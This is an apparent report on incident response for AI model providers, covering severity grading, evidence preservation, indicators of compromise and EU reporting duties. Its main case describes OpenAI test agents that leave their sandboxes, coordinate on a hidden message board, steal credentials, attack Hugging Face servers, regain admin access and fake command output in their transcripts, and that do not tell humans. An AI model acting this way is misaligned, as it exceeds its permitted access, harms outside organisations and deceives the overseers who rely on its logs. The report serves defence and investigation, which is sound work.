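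False alarms are another difficulty. As of August, OpenAI had said little about how it would handle them, except that customers could share evidence if they wanted to appeal, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. A provider that cannot read the text should therefore ask the customer for an explanation before suspending an account, unless the alert suggests immediate danger. The contract can set a deadline for the reply and require the customer to preserve the relevant conversations until both sides have closed the case.

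## Judging how severe an event is

A provider with one incident team may discover a broad jailbreak, a stolen key and an altered checkpoint on the same day, and must then decide which to deal with first. A severity grade lets staff compare different kinds of event. Security teams already have severity scales, but these were designed mostly for software flaws and service failures.

### What a vulnerability score measures

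The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software and hardware from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sets out version 4.0, in which an analyst first describes how hard the flaw is to exploit, including whether the attacker needs an account or a victim's help. The analyst then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. A formula turns these choices into a base score, which users can adjust for known attacks and their own circumstances.

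Suppose a server that stores a model has a flaw that lets anyone on the internet download every file without logging in, but not change or delete any. The formula gives the flaw a score of 8.7, in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9) and just below "critical". The flaw would get the same score if the server held only files of little value, because the analyst rates the loss of confidentiality as high whenever an attacker can read everything.

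A provider can adjust the score for the importance of its data, but only downwards, because the default already assumes the highest importance. That highest setting covers catastrophic harm only to the organisation or people associated with it, such as employees and customers. CVSS has a special value for physical injury, but analysts can use it only for flaws that affect integrity or availability. Copying weights affects neither, so the chance that a thief will use the model to help build a weapon cannot raise the score. FIRST puts monetary losses and threats to life outside the scope of CVSS and tells users to consider them separately. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database of software flaws, also states that CVSS is not a measure of risk.

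The score also measures the severity of a software flaw, not of the theft. An engineer who copies the weights with a valid password has exploited no software flaw, so there is nothing to score. If an outsider exploits a flaw, the flaw's base score is the same whether they take one file or the whole model.

CVSS may be poor at ranking attacks on models in general. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied CVSS and three similar systems to 56 attacks on language models, including eight extraction attacks. The scores varied little between attacks, particularly on factors with a fixed set of values, such as those in CVSS. However, the scores came from three language models. The researchers averaged and checked the models' ratings, and averaging may have hidden some real differences.

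### The US national scoring system

CISA uses a different system, NCISS, to judge how much an incident matters to the country. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list eight attributes: the effect on services, the information lost, how hard recovery will be, where in the network the activity took place, what the attacker did, who the attacker is, how far other sectors depend on the victim, and the potential national impact. As *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains, each answer has a score *s* and each attribute a weight *w*, and the total is a weighted average between 0 and 100:

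total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₈*s*₈, where the weights add up to 1.

NCISS rates incidents, so it can at least be applied to a theft. If someone copies a model and the service keeps running, there is no effect on services. The information loss counts as a "proprietary information breach", which would also cover a stolen price list and is fourth of eight entries in a list that seems to run from least to most serious. Potential impact means the effect on the country if the victim's service stopped completely, so it doesn't measure the danger from a second, working copy.

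Recoverability fits model theft much better. Its worst value is "not recoverable", and CISA's example is sensitive data stolen and posted publicly. But the score is a weighted average, so one extreme value has a limited effect. If the eight weights were equal, the worst value for recoverability would add only 12.5 points out of 100. The real weights are different, and US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* uses notional ones, so outsiders cannot calculate the official score for a stolen model.

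The total corresponds to one of seven priority levels, from white (negligible) to black (emergency). The second highest, red, is for incidents likely to have a significant impact on matters such as public safety or national security. The theft of a leading model could reasonably fit that description even if its total fell below the red level.

### Six questions that decide severity

A scale for attacks on models needs to measure what the attacker gained as well as what the provider lost. Six questions cover most of this.

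| Question | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model, and has anyone released it? | Weaker than models anyone can download | More capable than any public model, or withheld as dangerous |
| How complete is the loss? | A few answers, or files that cannot run | All the weights, or encrypted weights and their key |
| Who has it? | A curious hobbyist | A state agency, a criminal group or an unknown person |
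| Can the provider undo it? | Cancelling a key ends the access | Copies exist outside the provider's control |
| Is it continuing? | The access ended last week | Data is leaving now |
| How sure is the provider? | Complete logs exclude anything worse | Logs are missing or contradict each other |

The first question matters most for theft. Someone who steals an old model that is weaker than a free one gains little, although the same break-in could have reached a better model. Stealing a model that customers can use but not download is more serious, because the thief gains control over it. It is still less serious than stealing an unreleased model, because the model's abilities were already available to customers. Staff can use RAND's categories of attacker to answer the third question. They should also note whether the holder has enough computers to run the model and whether they are likely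 to publish it.

The record should state an event's grade separately from the level of confidence that it happened, and the two should not be multiplied. On a scale from 1 to 4, a 25 per cent chance of a grade 4 event would give 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as a minor event that certainly happened. But a 25 per cent chance that a thief has the company's best model needs a much faster response than a minor event does.

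### Published scales for AI

Several published schemes cover some of these questions. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition, recommends that staff sort incidents by severity, "blast radius" (how far the damage spreads), regulatory exposure and effect on customers. It also recommends that each organisation define its own severity criteria in its response plans. The framework puts the theft of weights and the copying of a model through its answers in one category, so a provider that uses this category has to separate them when grading severity.

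*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) offers a scale from L0 to L6 for AI agents that an attacker has manipulated. The level depends on the worst action the agent took, judged by whether it needed special privileges, went beyond the user's task or was irreversible. L6 is for chains of actions that get worse, such as sending private content to an outsider and then deleting the record of sending it. In one experiment, a defence that stopped every attack by the usual measure still let the agent act outside its task.

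This scale would suit a model that tries to copy its own weights, because it covers reversibility and can be applied using logs. But it grades the action, with little regard for the value of what was taken. The example of L6 involves one email account, while a single command that copied an entire model might not reach L6 because it involves no chain of actions.

Microsoft (2023) published a severity classification for flaws in its AI products, mainly to help its engineers and outside researchers discuss reported flaws. Like CVSS, it rates weaknesses, so a provider still has to grade what someone did with them. In later advice on AI incidents, Microsoft argues that severity "resists simple quantification" and that a framework can guide judgement but not replace it.

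Scales based on harm, by contrast, give a theft a high grade only after the provider has missed its chance to limit the damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the top level for physical harm starts at a million deaths and the top level for financial loss at 100 billion dollars. On the day of a theft, nobody has died and the financial loss is unknown, so such a scale would not yet give the theft a high grade.

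### An illustrative four-level scale

The following scale is an example, not a standard. Staff choose the most severe grade whose description fits the event, so a mild answer to one question does not offset a serious answer to another.

| Grade | What has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | An attempt failed, or staff have fully reversed its effects | The responsible team deals with it in working hours |
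| 2, serious | Someone used a restricted model or another person's account, collected answers on a small scale, or copied weights no better than public ones | An investigator starts the same day |
| 3, major | Someone copied a model's abilities on a large scale, took part of a leading model's weights or altered a model in use; or there is an unexplained sign of a grade 4 event | The incident team works without a break until it has contained the event, and executives know within hours |
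| 4, critical | An outsider has usable weights of a leading model, or someone can use a stolen, altered or jailbroken model to cause deaths on a large scale | Staff may shut down systems without waiting for permission |

Guardrail violations fit the same scale. A blocked attempt is grade 1, a single success is usually grade 2 and a broad bypass is grade 3. A bypass that reliably gives real help with a biological weapon is grade 4, even if only one account has found it.

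### Three cases and the facts that change them

In a hypothetical distillation campaign, linked accounts collect 20 million answers to programming problems in six weeks. Payment records connect the accounts to a commercial rival, and the provider has closed them. The event is grade 3 because the copying was extensive and the provider cannot take the answers back, although nobody has stolen the weights.

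In the second case, a contractor shares a login with friends, who use a restricted model to build websites. Outsiders reportedly did something similar with Claude Mythos. Staff can end the access by cancelling the login, so the case starts at grade 2.

In the third case, one of the 100 files in an unreleased checkpoint no longer matches its signed hash. No server has loaded the file, and a failing disk is the most likely cause. But anyone who could write to the file could probably read it too, so a mismatch may be the first sign of a theft. The event therefore starts at grade 3, so that the incident team checks the storage and network logs at once.

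| Case | First grade | A fact that raises it | A fact that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation campaign | 3 | The rival releases a model that gives reliable weapons advice, and its answers closely match those the accounts collected: grade 4 | The accounts belong to a reseller, and only 200,000 of the requests follow the template: grade 2 |
| Contractor's login | 2 | The login could also open the weight storage, and the log shows a complete copy going to an outside server: grade 4 | The provider's files contain an approval for everyone who used the login: grade 1 |
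| Hash mismatch | 3 | The account that changed the file also read the other 99, and a similar amount of data left the network: grade 4 | The disk reported errors that day in the same part of the file: grade 1 |

If one of the contractor's friends had used the restricted model to find flaws in a bank's software, the case would rise to grade 3 or 4, depending on what the friend could do with those flaws. The scale does not mention this exact situation, so someone has to judge the grade and record the reason.

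### Is distillation comparable to weight theft?

Some people would call the first case theft of the model, while others would call it a breach of the terms of service that should rank no higher than grade 2.

Just Security argues that extraction is a security risk because it lets a company gain advanced abilities without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind them. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. A student model learns from whatever answers its developer selects, so it may learn the skills without the refusals, and it doesn't include the provider's classifiers. If the developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use the model. Just Security also reports that the Chinese military has signed dozens of contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that commercial laboratories' models can reach the military, but not that extracted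 answers made those systems more useful.

However, the provider sold the answers, though to people who lied about who they were. The article favours sanctions but acknowledges that the law is unsettled on whether answers collected this way count as trade secrets. Distillation is also common practice in the industry. The article responds to the charge that the American companies are hypocrites by arguing that the campaigns relied on fraudulent accounts and that the national security interest does not depend on whether those companies behaved well. This is a reasonable case for government action, but it does not show how much damage a campaign did.

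The damage depends mostly on how much a model gains from copying another, and the public evidence of that gain is weak. Just Security concedes that the gain is difficult to measure from outside and probably varies with the ability copied, the design of the student model and the skill of the laboratory. It reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. According to Uren, DeepSeek's own technical report put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. The difference between these figures does not show that distillation narrowed the gap, because they may not measure it in the same way and the company's own research could have narrowed it.

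A better test would be to train two copies of the same student model, one with the extracted answers and one without, and compare them. An accused company could run this test but has little reason to publish the result. The provider could also run it by training a student on the answers in its own logs, but it would have to guess what other data the accused company used.

Distillation also leaves a rival with much more work to do than theft does. Uren writes that DeepSeek released V4 late because it had tried and failed to train the model on Huawei's chips. If DeepSeek used extracted answers, as American companies and agencies allege, it still needed good training chips. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run them. Someone who stole an unreleased model would also have it before the public did, instead of being months behind.

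For these reasons, distillation should usually rank below the theft of the same model's complete weights, but distillation that collects millions of answers should rank well above an ordinary breach of the terms of service. The topic matters as much as the volume. Twenty million answers about programming are a serious commercial loss and may help the rival build a better hacking tool, but they probably contain little about growing pathogens. If the provider finds that the accounts used a jailbreak to get 50,000 detailed answers about pathogens, it should treat that smaller collection as more severe.

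### Grading near misses

Near misses cause no harm, so a scale based only on results would give them all grade 1. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends that severity criteria cover the data and resources a model could have reached as well as what it did. The same reasoning applies to human intruders. If a leading model's weights were in the folder left open for an hour, and the complete log showed that no outsider had read them, the record could list an actual grade of 1 and a potential grade of 4.

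The potential grade should determine how quickly staff repair the fault and how thoroughly they investigate it. Incident counts should use the actual grade, because otherwise a company that records its near misses will look less safe than one that ignores them.

Staff should also record what prevented the harm. If the outbound limit blocked a transfer, the safeguard worked and would probably work again. If the transfer stopped because the thief's disk was full, the provider was lucky, and a later attempt with more storage might succeed.

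### When the extent is unknown

Existing systems treat missing information differently. If a published flaw comes with no details, the National Vulnerability Database assumes the worst and scores it 10.0. CISA places data loss that is "suspected but not identified" second lowest of eight values, just above no impact. CISA asks agencies for their best estimate when they first report and for updates as they learn more.

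Neither approach works well alone for stolen models, so a provider can grade an event by the worst outcome that the evidence makes realistic. If every unexplained event were grade 4, staff would shut down systems for disk errors and soon stop taking the grade seriously. If unknown losses started near the bottom, the provider would respond more slowly to a thief who deleted the logs than to one who left them intact. Under the evidence-based rule, a missing log entry on a machine that never held weights might be grade 1, while an hour of missing entries on the main weight storage during a confirmed break-in should be grade 4.

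The first grade must be provisional and able to rise, because the first evidence often covers only part of an event. Fireworks AI at first believed that Notion had lost only test data. If it had treated that belief as final, it would have had no reason to keep investigating. Managers may also resist a higher grade because it makes the earlier one look like a mistake. A provider can reduce this resistance by labelling every early grade as provisional and setting a time for the next review, such as four hours later.

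Raising a grade should be easier than lowering it. Any member of the incident team could raise a grade immediately, but lowering one would require a second person's agreement and evidence that rules out the more serious explanation. Finding no sign of copying justifies a lower grade only if the logs would have shown copying. If the relevant logs do not exist, the grade should not be lowered, even after weeks with no sign of misuse, because a thief can keep a stolen model for months before using it.

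Each change of grade needs its own entry with the time, the old and new grades, the fact that prompted the change and the person who made it. For example, a team might lower a hash mismatch from grade 3 to grade 1 at noon because of a disk error. If an engineer finds at five o'clock that the error was on a different disk, the team can see from the entry which conclusion to reopen.

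## Preserving evidence and writing indicators of compromise

Stopping an attack can destroy evidence, as when staff wipe a compromised server and lose the record of what the intruder copied. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a useful guide to what investigators need, because Hugging Face, an outside investigator and the company whose AI agents carried out the attack all published reports.

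### The attack by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents without the safeguards that customers' models have. They ran in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

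The sandboxes shared an internal server called Artifactory, from which the agents installed software. The agents discovered they could leave each other messages there by writing them as folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the software that scored their tasks worked.

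| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it found in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server reveal its settings, including credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
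| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |

### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed it

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise in its security signals. It recognised the attack by correlating several of these signals. The agents first obtained credentials from its servers early on a Saturday, and the company locked them out on the Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

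Hugging Face then reconstructed about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. It recovered them from logs that the agents had left on an outside code sandbox, according to its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. This is why the reconstruction covers the two days before the agents got into the company's servers. Hugging Face was partly lucky, because it would have recovered much less if the agents had deleted those logs.

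The agents performed 7,677 of the actions on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. One person reading all 17,600 actions at a minute each would need more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used language models instead and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR had the same difficulty until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity classifiers. A provider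 should therefore choose and test a model for this work before it needs one.

Investigators also have to check the model's findings. METR used about $400,000 worth of API credits in six days, mostly to have AI agents review transcripts too long for people to read. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. An AI-written finding should cite the log lines behind it so that a person can check it.

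Conclusions about what the attackers did not do are weaker still. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its databases, but Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this finding covers only the machines and logs the company examined.

### How OpenAI traced the attack to itself

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, the alert on OpenAI's systems led investigators to ExploitGym. They found that the agents had been storing files in an outside account belonging to a user of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Staff preserved the files and found Hugging Face credentials among them.

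When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The account and hostname made a coincidence very unlikely. The shared credentials alone could have been a coincidence, because the agents had found some credentials in public places where anyone could have copied them.

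OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a program scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the Artifactory server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the server offline and preserved its storage.

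The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The evidence of 27 June existed, so a rule requiring every new incident file to link to earlier alerts about the same system might have brought it to the leaders' attention.

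### What METR could and could not establish

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the message board. The reasoning revealed motives that network logs could not have shown. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and at most six considered telling a human about the misbehaviour, though none did.

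OpenAI selected the investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set was misleading because it contained only about 30 per cent of the attack activity. The final set came mainly from a simpler search for the part of the file path shared by all messages on the main board. To test this set, METR looked for the agents that had written 100 random messages. It found the exact action for 93 and traced six more to an agent. Any provider can use this check to estimate how much of an attack its evidence covers.

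The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. METR therefore estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. If an agent saw the time *t*₁ and then, *n* steps later, the time *t*₂, the estimate for step *k* is

*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *k* / *n*.

Suppose an agent sees the time as 10:00 and, 40 steps later, as 10:30. The formula puts step 20 at 10:15, but if one early step took 25 minutes, step 20 actually happened at about 10:27. METR checked the method against exact times for 20 actions and found it accurate in most cases, but a timestamp on every action would have made estimation unnecessary.

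| Question | Decisive record | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do to Hugging Face? | The agents' logs on the outside sandbox | Actions that left no trace there |
| Who was responsible? | Credentials, hostname and storage account that both companies had found | An alert at OpenAI while the attack was under way |
| Why did they do it? | Transcripts that included the agents' reasoning | Parts lost when containers (the agents' isolated workspaces) reset, and the ends of some transcripts |
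| How did they cooperate? | The copy of the message board | Messages from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new server, and proof that nobody had altered later ones |

METR also could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with METR, and could redact non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions it did not mark removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms.

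### The order of work after an alert

Staff should normally preserve evidence in this order.

1. **Stop deletion.** Suspend automatic deletion of every log that might be relevant, and ask suppliers to do the same. The suspension needs an end date, because it overrides the usual limits on storing customers' text.
2. **Copy volatile data.** This is data that disappears when a machine restarts, such as the contents of its memory, its running programs and its open connections. METR estimated that container resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they had found the board.
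3. **Hash and store each artefact.** Calculate the hash at the moment of copying. Investigators then work on a second copy and leave the first untouched.
4. **Record who handled it.** Each entry gives the artefact, its hash, the time, the person and what they did with it.
5. **Contain the attack.** Cut off the intruder's access, then repair or rebuild the systems.

Suppose an engineer copies a server's memory at 12:40 and gives the copy to an outside investigator at 15:00. If the hash the investigator calculates matches the original, the copy has not changed. If it differs, the custody record shows who had the copy between those times.

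The record should also cover changes to the affected systems. OpenAI's list of events shows that workloads and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July. Responders started to stop the tests at 17:37. The list does not show whether staff deleted them, which would be a repair, or the agents did, which might be an attempt to hide evidence.

Containment has to come first if weights or customer data are leaving, if the attack is harming another organisation, or if the intruder is deleting evidence. It should also come first when someone could use the access to endanger lives. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took full control of a machine outside their container. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within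 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Staff can often contain an attack without losing much evidence. They can disconnect a machine from the network but leave it running, so its memory survives, or disable an account without deleting it. OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. It also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, which destroys evidence unless someone has copied their contents first.

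However, staff should not leave dangerous evidence where they found it. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material, and the code for using it, in a part of the server that anyone could read, and made themselves administrators again. Once staff have copied a stolen key as evidence, they should remove the original and replace the key.

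### Artefacts for each kind of event

The table lists what to preserve first. Its last column gives the evidence that is likely to disappear soonest.

| Event | Artefacts | Likely to disappear first |
|---|---|---|
| Weight exfiltration | Storage and outbound network logs; key-management records; inventory of copies; memory of the machine that read the files | Memory and open connections |
| Model extraction | Request log; prompts and outputs; account and payment links; records of the provider's own interventions | Prompts and outputs |
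| Unauthorised access | Login records; the permissions in force at the time; the supplier's logs | Active sessions and the supplier's logs |
| Tampering | The altered file or checkpoint and the last good one; signed manifests; change history; the complete running instructions | The running version, when a server restarts |
| Guardrail violation | The whole conversation; classifier scores and versions; settings needed to rerun the prompt | The text of the conversation |
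| Attack by the provider's own agents | Transcripts with reasoning; commands as the host machine received them; network logs; task instructions; active safeguards; the model itself | Files and programs inside the container |

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has argued that an investigation into an agent's misbehaviour should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Investigators need training records as well as the incident's logs to answer the last question.

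The model is evidence too, because investigators can rerun it in the same situation and see what it does. OpenAI sensibly locked away the weights of the research model behind most of the attack, but METR could not query the model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. A provider could keep a machine with no network access where approved investigators can run such a model.

### Keeping logs out of an intruder's reach

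An append-only log store, which refuses changes to old entries, is safer with a hash chain. The chain makes any change detectable even if someone gets around the store's rule. The system calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If an intruder alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

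An intruder who controls the whole store could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. The system should therefore send the latest hash to a separate organisation or account every few minutes. The intruder can then rewrite only the entries added since the last hash was sent. Like a signature, a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

OpenAI's agents tried several ways of changing their records. Some edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate system produced. Others took over the program that carried out their commands, which let them appear to run one command while running another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

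METR found false results of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All were small and obvious tests, although METR could have missed more careful fakes. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

To catch this kind of deception, the provider needs a second record from outside the agent's container. The host machine can log which programs start, and the network equipment can log connections. If the transcript shows a command that waits for one second and the host's log shows a program contacting an outside server, somebody should investigate.

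Logs need separate administrators as well as separate storage. The 956 passwords and keys that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report any interference with the tool, but an intruder who wanted to hide might have used those credentials to interfere with it. The log store's administrators should therefore use their own login system, and production systems should hold no password that allows logs to be deleted from the store.

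The message board did not have this protection. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had held administrator access to the server. METR saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages, but it had no transcripts from the days after 13 July and could not rule out later changes. A daily copy in a separate account would have shown whether messages had been changed, for all but the last day.

Accurate clocks matter most when evidence comes from several companies. On 11 July, an agent uploaded the malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35, and Hugging Face's server opened it at 04:38. If Hugging Face's clock had been four minutes slow, its log would have shown the opening at 04:34, one minute before the upload time in OpenAI's records. Systems should synchronise their clocks with a common time source and log any difference they correct.

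### Two indicators as structured records

An indicator should specify what to search for, where and for how long. STIX 2.1, a common standard for sharing threat information, has fields for a search pattern, the period when it is valid and a confidence from 0 to 100. Without a validity period, staff at another company might block an address months after the attacker stopped using it.

The table turns two details from OpenAI's report into indicators. The confidence values, thresholds and expiry dates are illustrative.

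| Field | Fixed trace | Behavioural indicator |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | A local user named "minizfe78" | A dataset-processing server that fetches one file at least 100 times in 10 minutes and uploads files to the same dataset |
| Where to look | User list and login records of Artifactory servers | Download and upload logs |
| Seen during the attack (UTC) | 26 June, 20:37, to 5 July | 11 to 13 July |
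| Meaning of a match | An agent created an administrator account | An attacker is sending commands to the server through a dataset |
| Confidence | 95 | 60 |
| Innocent explanation | Almost none | A faulty program that keeps retrying |
| Expiry of live alerts | 5 October 2026 | 13 July 2027, with a review every three months |
| Supporting artefact | Preserved storage of the old server | Command file and results from the dataset |
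| Response | Disable the account and copy its activity | Disconnect the server but leave it running |

The behavioural indicator describes how the agents controlled Hugging Face's servers. Their program fetched a command file from a public dataset every five seconds, or 120 times in 10 minutes, and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The threshold of 100 allows for a few failed requests.

An indicator's confidence is the estimated chance that a match has the stated meaning, regardless of severity. Staff should lower it if matches turn out to be innocent, and keep a record of the old value and the reason for the change.

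The expiry date applies only to live alerts. Staff can still use an expired indicator to search logs from the time of the attack. If a company discovers in December that it has kept its June login records, it should search them for the account name even though the alert expired in October.

### Why addresses go stale before patterns

An attacker can rent a new IP address for very little, and the old one may then pass to an honest customer. If attackers give up 10 per cent of their addresses each day, the share they still use after *t* days is 0.9ᵗ. This is 48 per cent after a week and 4 per cent after 30 days, by which time most matches could be false alarms.

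A list of addresses would have been even less useful against the attack on Hugging Face. The agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes and moved their command channel between public services that legitimate customers also use. Blocking those services would have harmed these customers, and the agents could have moved the channel again.

Changing a pattern usually takes more work, because the pattern comes from something the attacker needs to do. Before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, agents left messages in files. Two days later they were putting them in folder names, so a search for the old files would have found nothing. But both boards required agents to write to a server they needed only for installing software. By 20 July, the part of the server that held the new board contained about 20 million files and folders. METR's first inspection suggested that fewer than 5 per cent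 of those that weren't messages came from normal use. An alert on the number of new files and folders would probably have detected the board even if nobody knew what the messages looked like.

The security company Elastic says its existing detection rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen at each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion. Elastic sells those rules, and matching them to an attack afterwards is easier than detecting a new one. Still, stealing credentials from a server and using them to reach others is a familiar sequence, whether a person or an AI agent carries it out.

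Patterns also go out of date if they depend on details the attacker can easily change. If the agents' program had fetched its commands once a minute, it would have made only 10 requests in 10 minutes and stayed far below the threshold. A better rule would ignore the timing and raise an alert whenever a server that should only read datasets uploads a file to one.

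## Reporting to authorities: triggers, deadlines and contents

Four laws require AI developers to report serious incidents: the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Their drafters were mainly thinking of harm caused by models, so the laws cover model theft poorly. Under the three state laws, a developer does not normally have to report stolen weights unless the theft leads to a death or an injury.

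### Article 55 and the EU code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. They must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Some reports must also go to national authorities. The duty took effect in August 2025 and the Commission can enforce it from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that breaks the rules or supplies incomplete information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

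The Act does not define "undue delay" in days. The deadlines come from Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
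| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the breach is enough, and proof is not needed. Weekends probably count, since the code uses "business days" elsewhere but not here.

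According to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting rules. A company that has not signed still has the duty under Article 55 and must show in another way that it complies.

The code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. The five-day reporting period therefore starts even if an intruder opens a weight file without copying anything. A provider that records only transfers as "exfiltration" needs a separate label for access, or it could miss the deadline. The code does not define "associated assets", but a decryption key would probably qualify.

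The duty to report a theft is less certain than it appears in the table, because the Act's definition of a serious incident overrides the code's. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to one of the harms in the table other than a cybersecurity breach. The closest match for stolen weights is serious harm to property, and a provider could argue that it has lost no property because it still has the weights. That argument would be weak coming from a signatory, since the code explicitly mentions exfiltration and the Commission has endorsed the code, but stronger coming from a company that never signed.

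### What an EU report contains

The code lists nine items. The first seven belong in the initial report and all nine in the final one.

| Item | Where a provider would find it after a theft of weights |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or best estimates | Storage and network logs |
| 2. The harm and who suffered it | Severity assessment |
| 3. The chain of events | Reconstruction from preserved logs |
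| 4. The model involved | Model version and file hashes |
| 5. A description of the material showing the model's involvement | List of evidence artefacts |
| 6. What the provider has done or intends to do | Incident team's record of actions |
| 7. What it recommends that the authorities do | Decision by the incident team and its lawyers |
| 8. The root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs and any failed safeguards | Investigation report |
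| 9. Connected patterns found by monitoring, such as data on near misses | Register of near misses |

Item 8 suits incidents in which a model caused harm by what it wrote or did. If someone copied the weights with a stolen password, there are no relevant outputs, and the root cause is how the thief got the password. A provider that lacks some of the information can still file on time if the report states what is missing.

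The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related risks. A provider could therefore declare a theft resolved while the thief still has the model.

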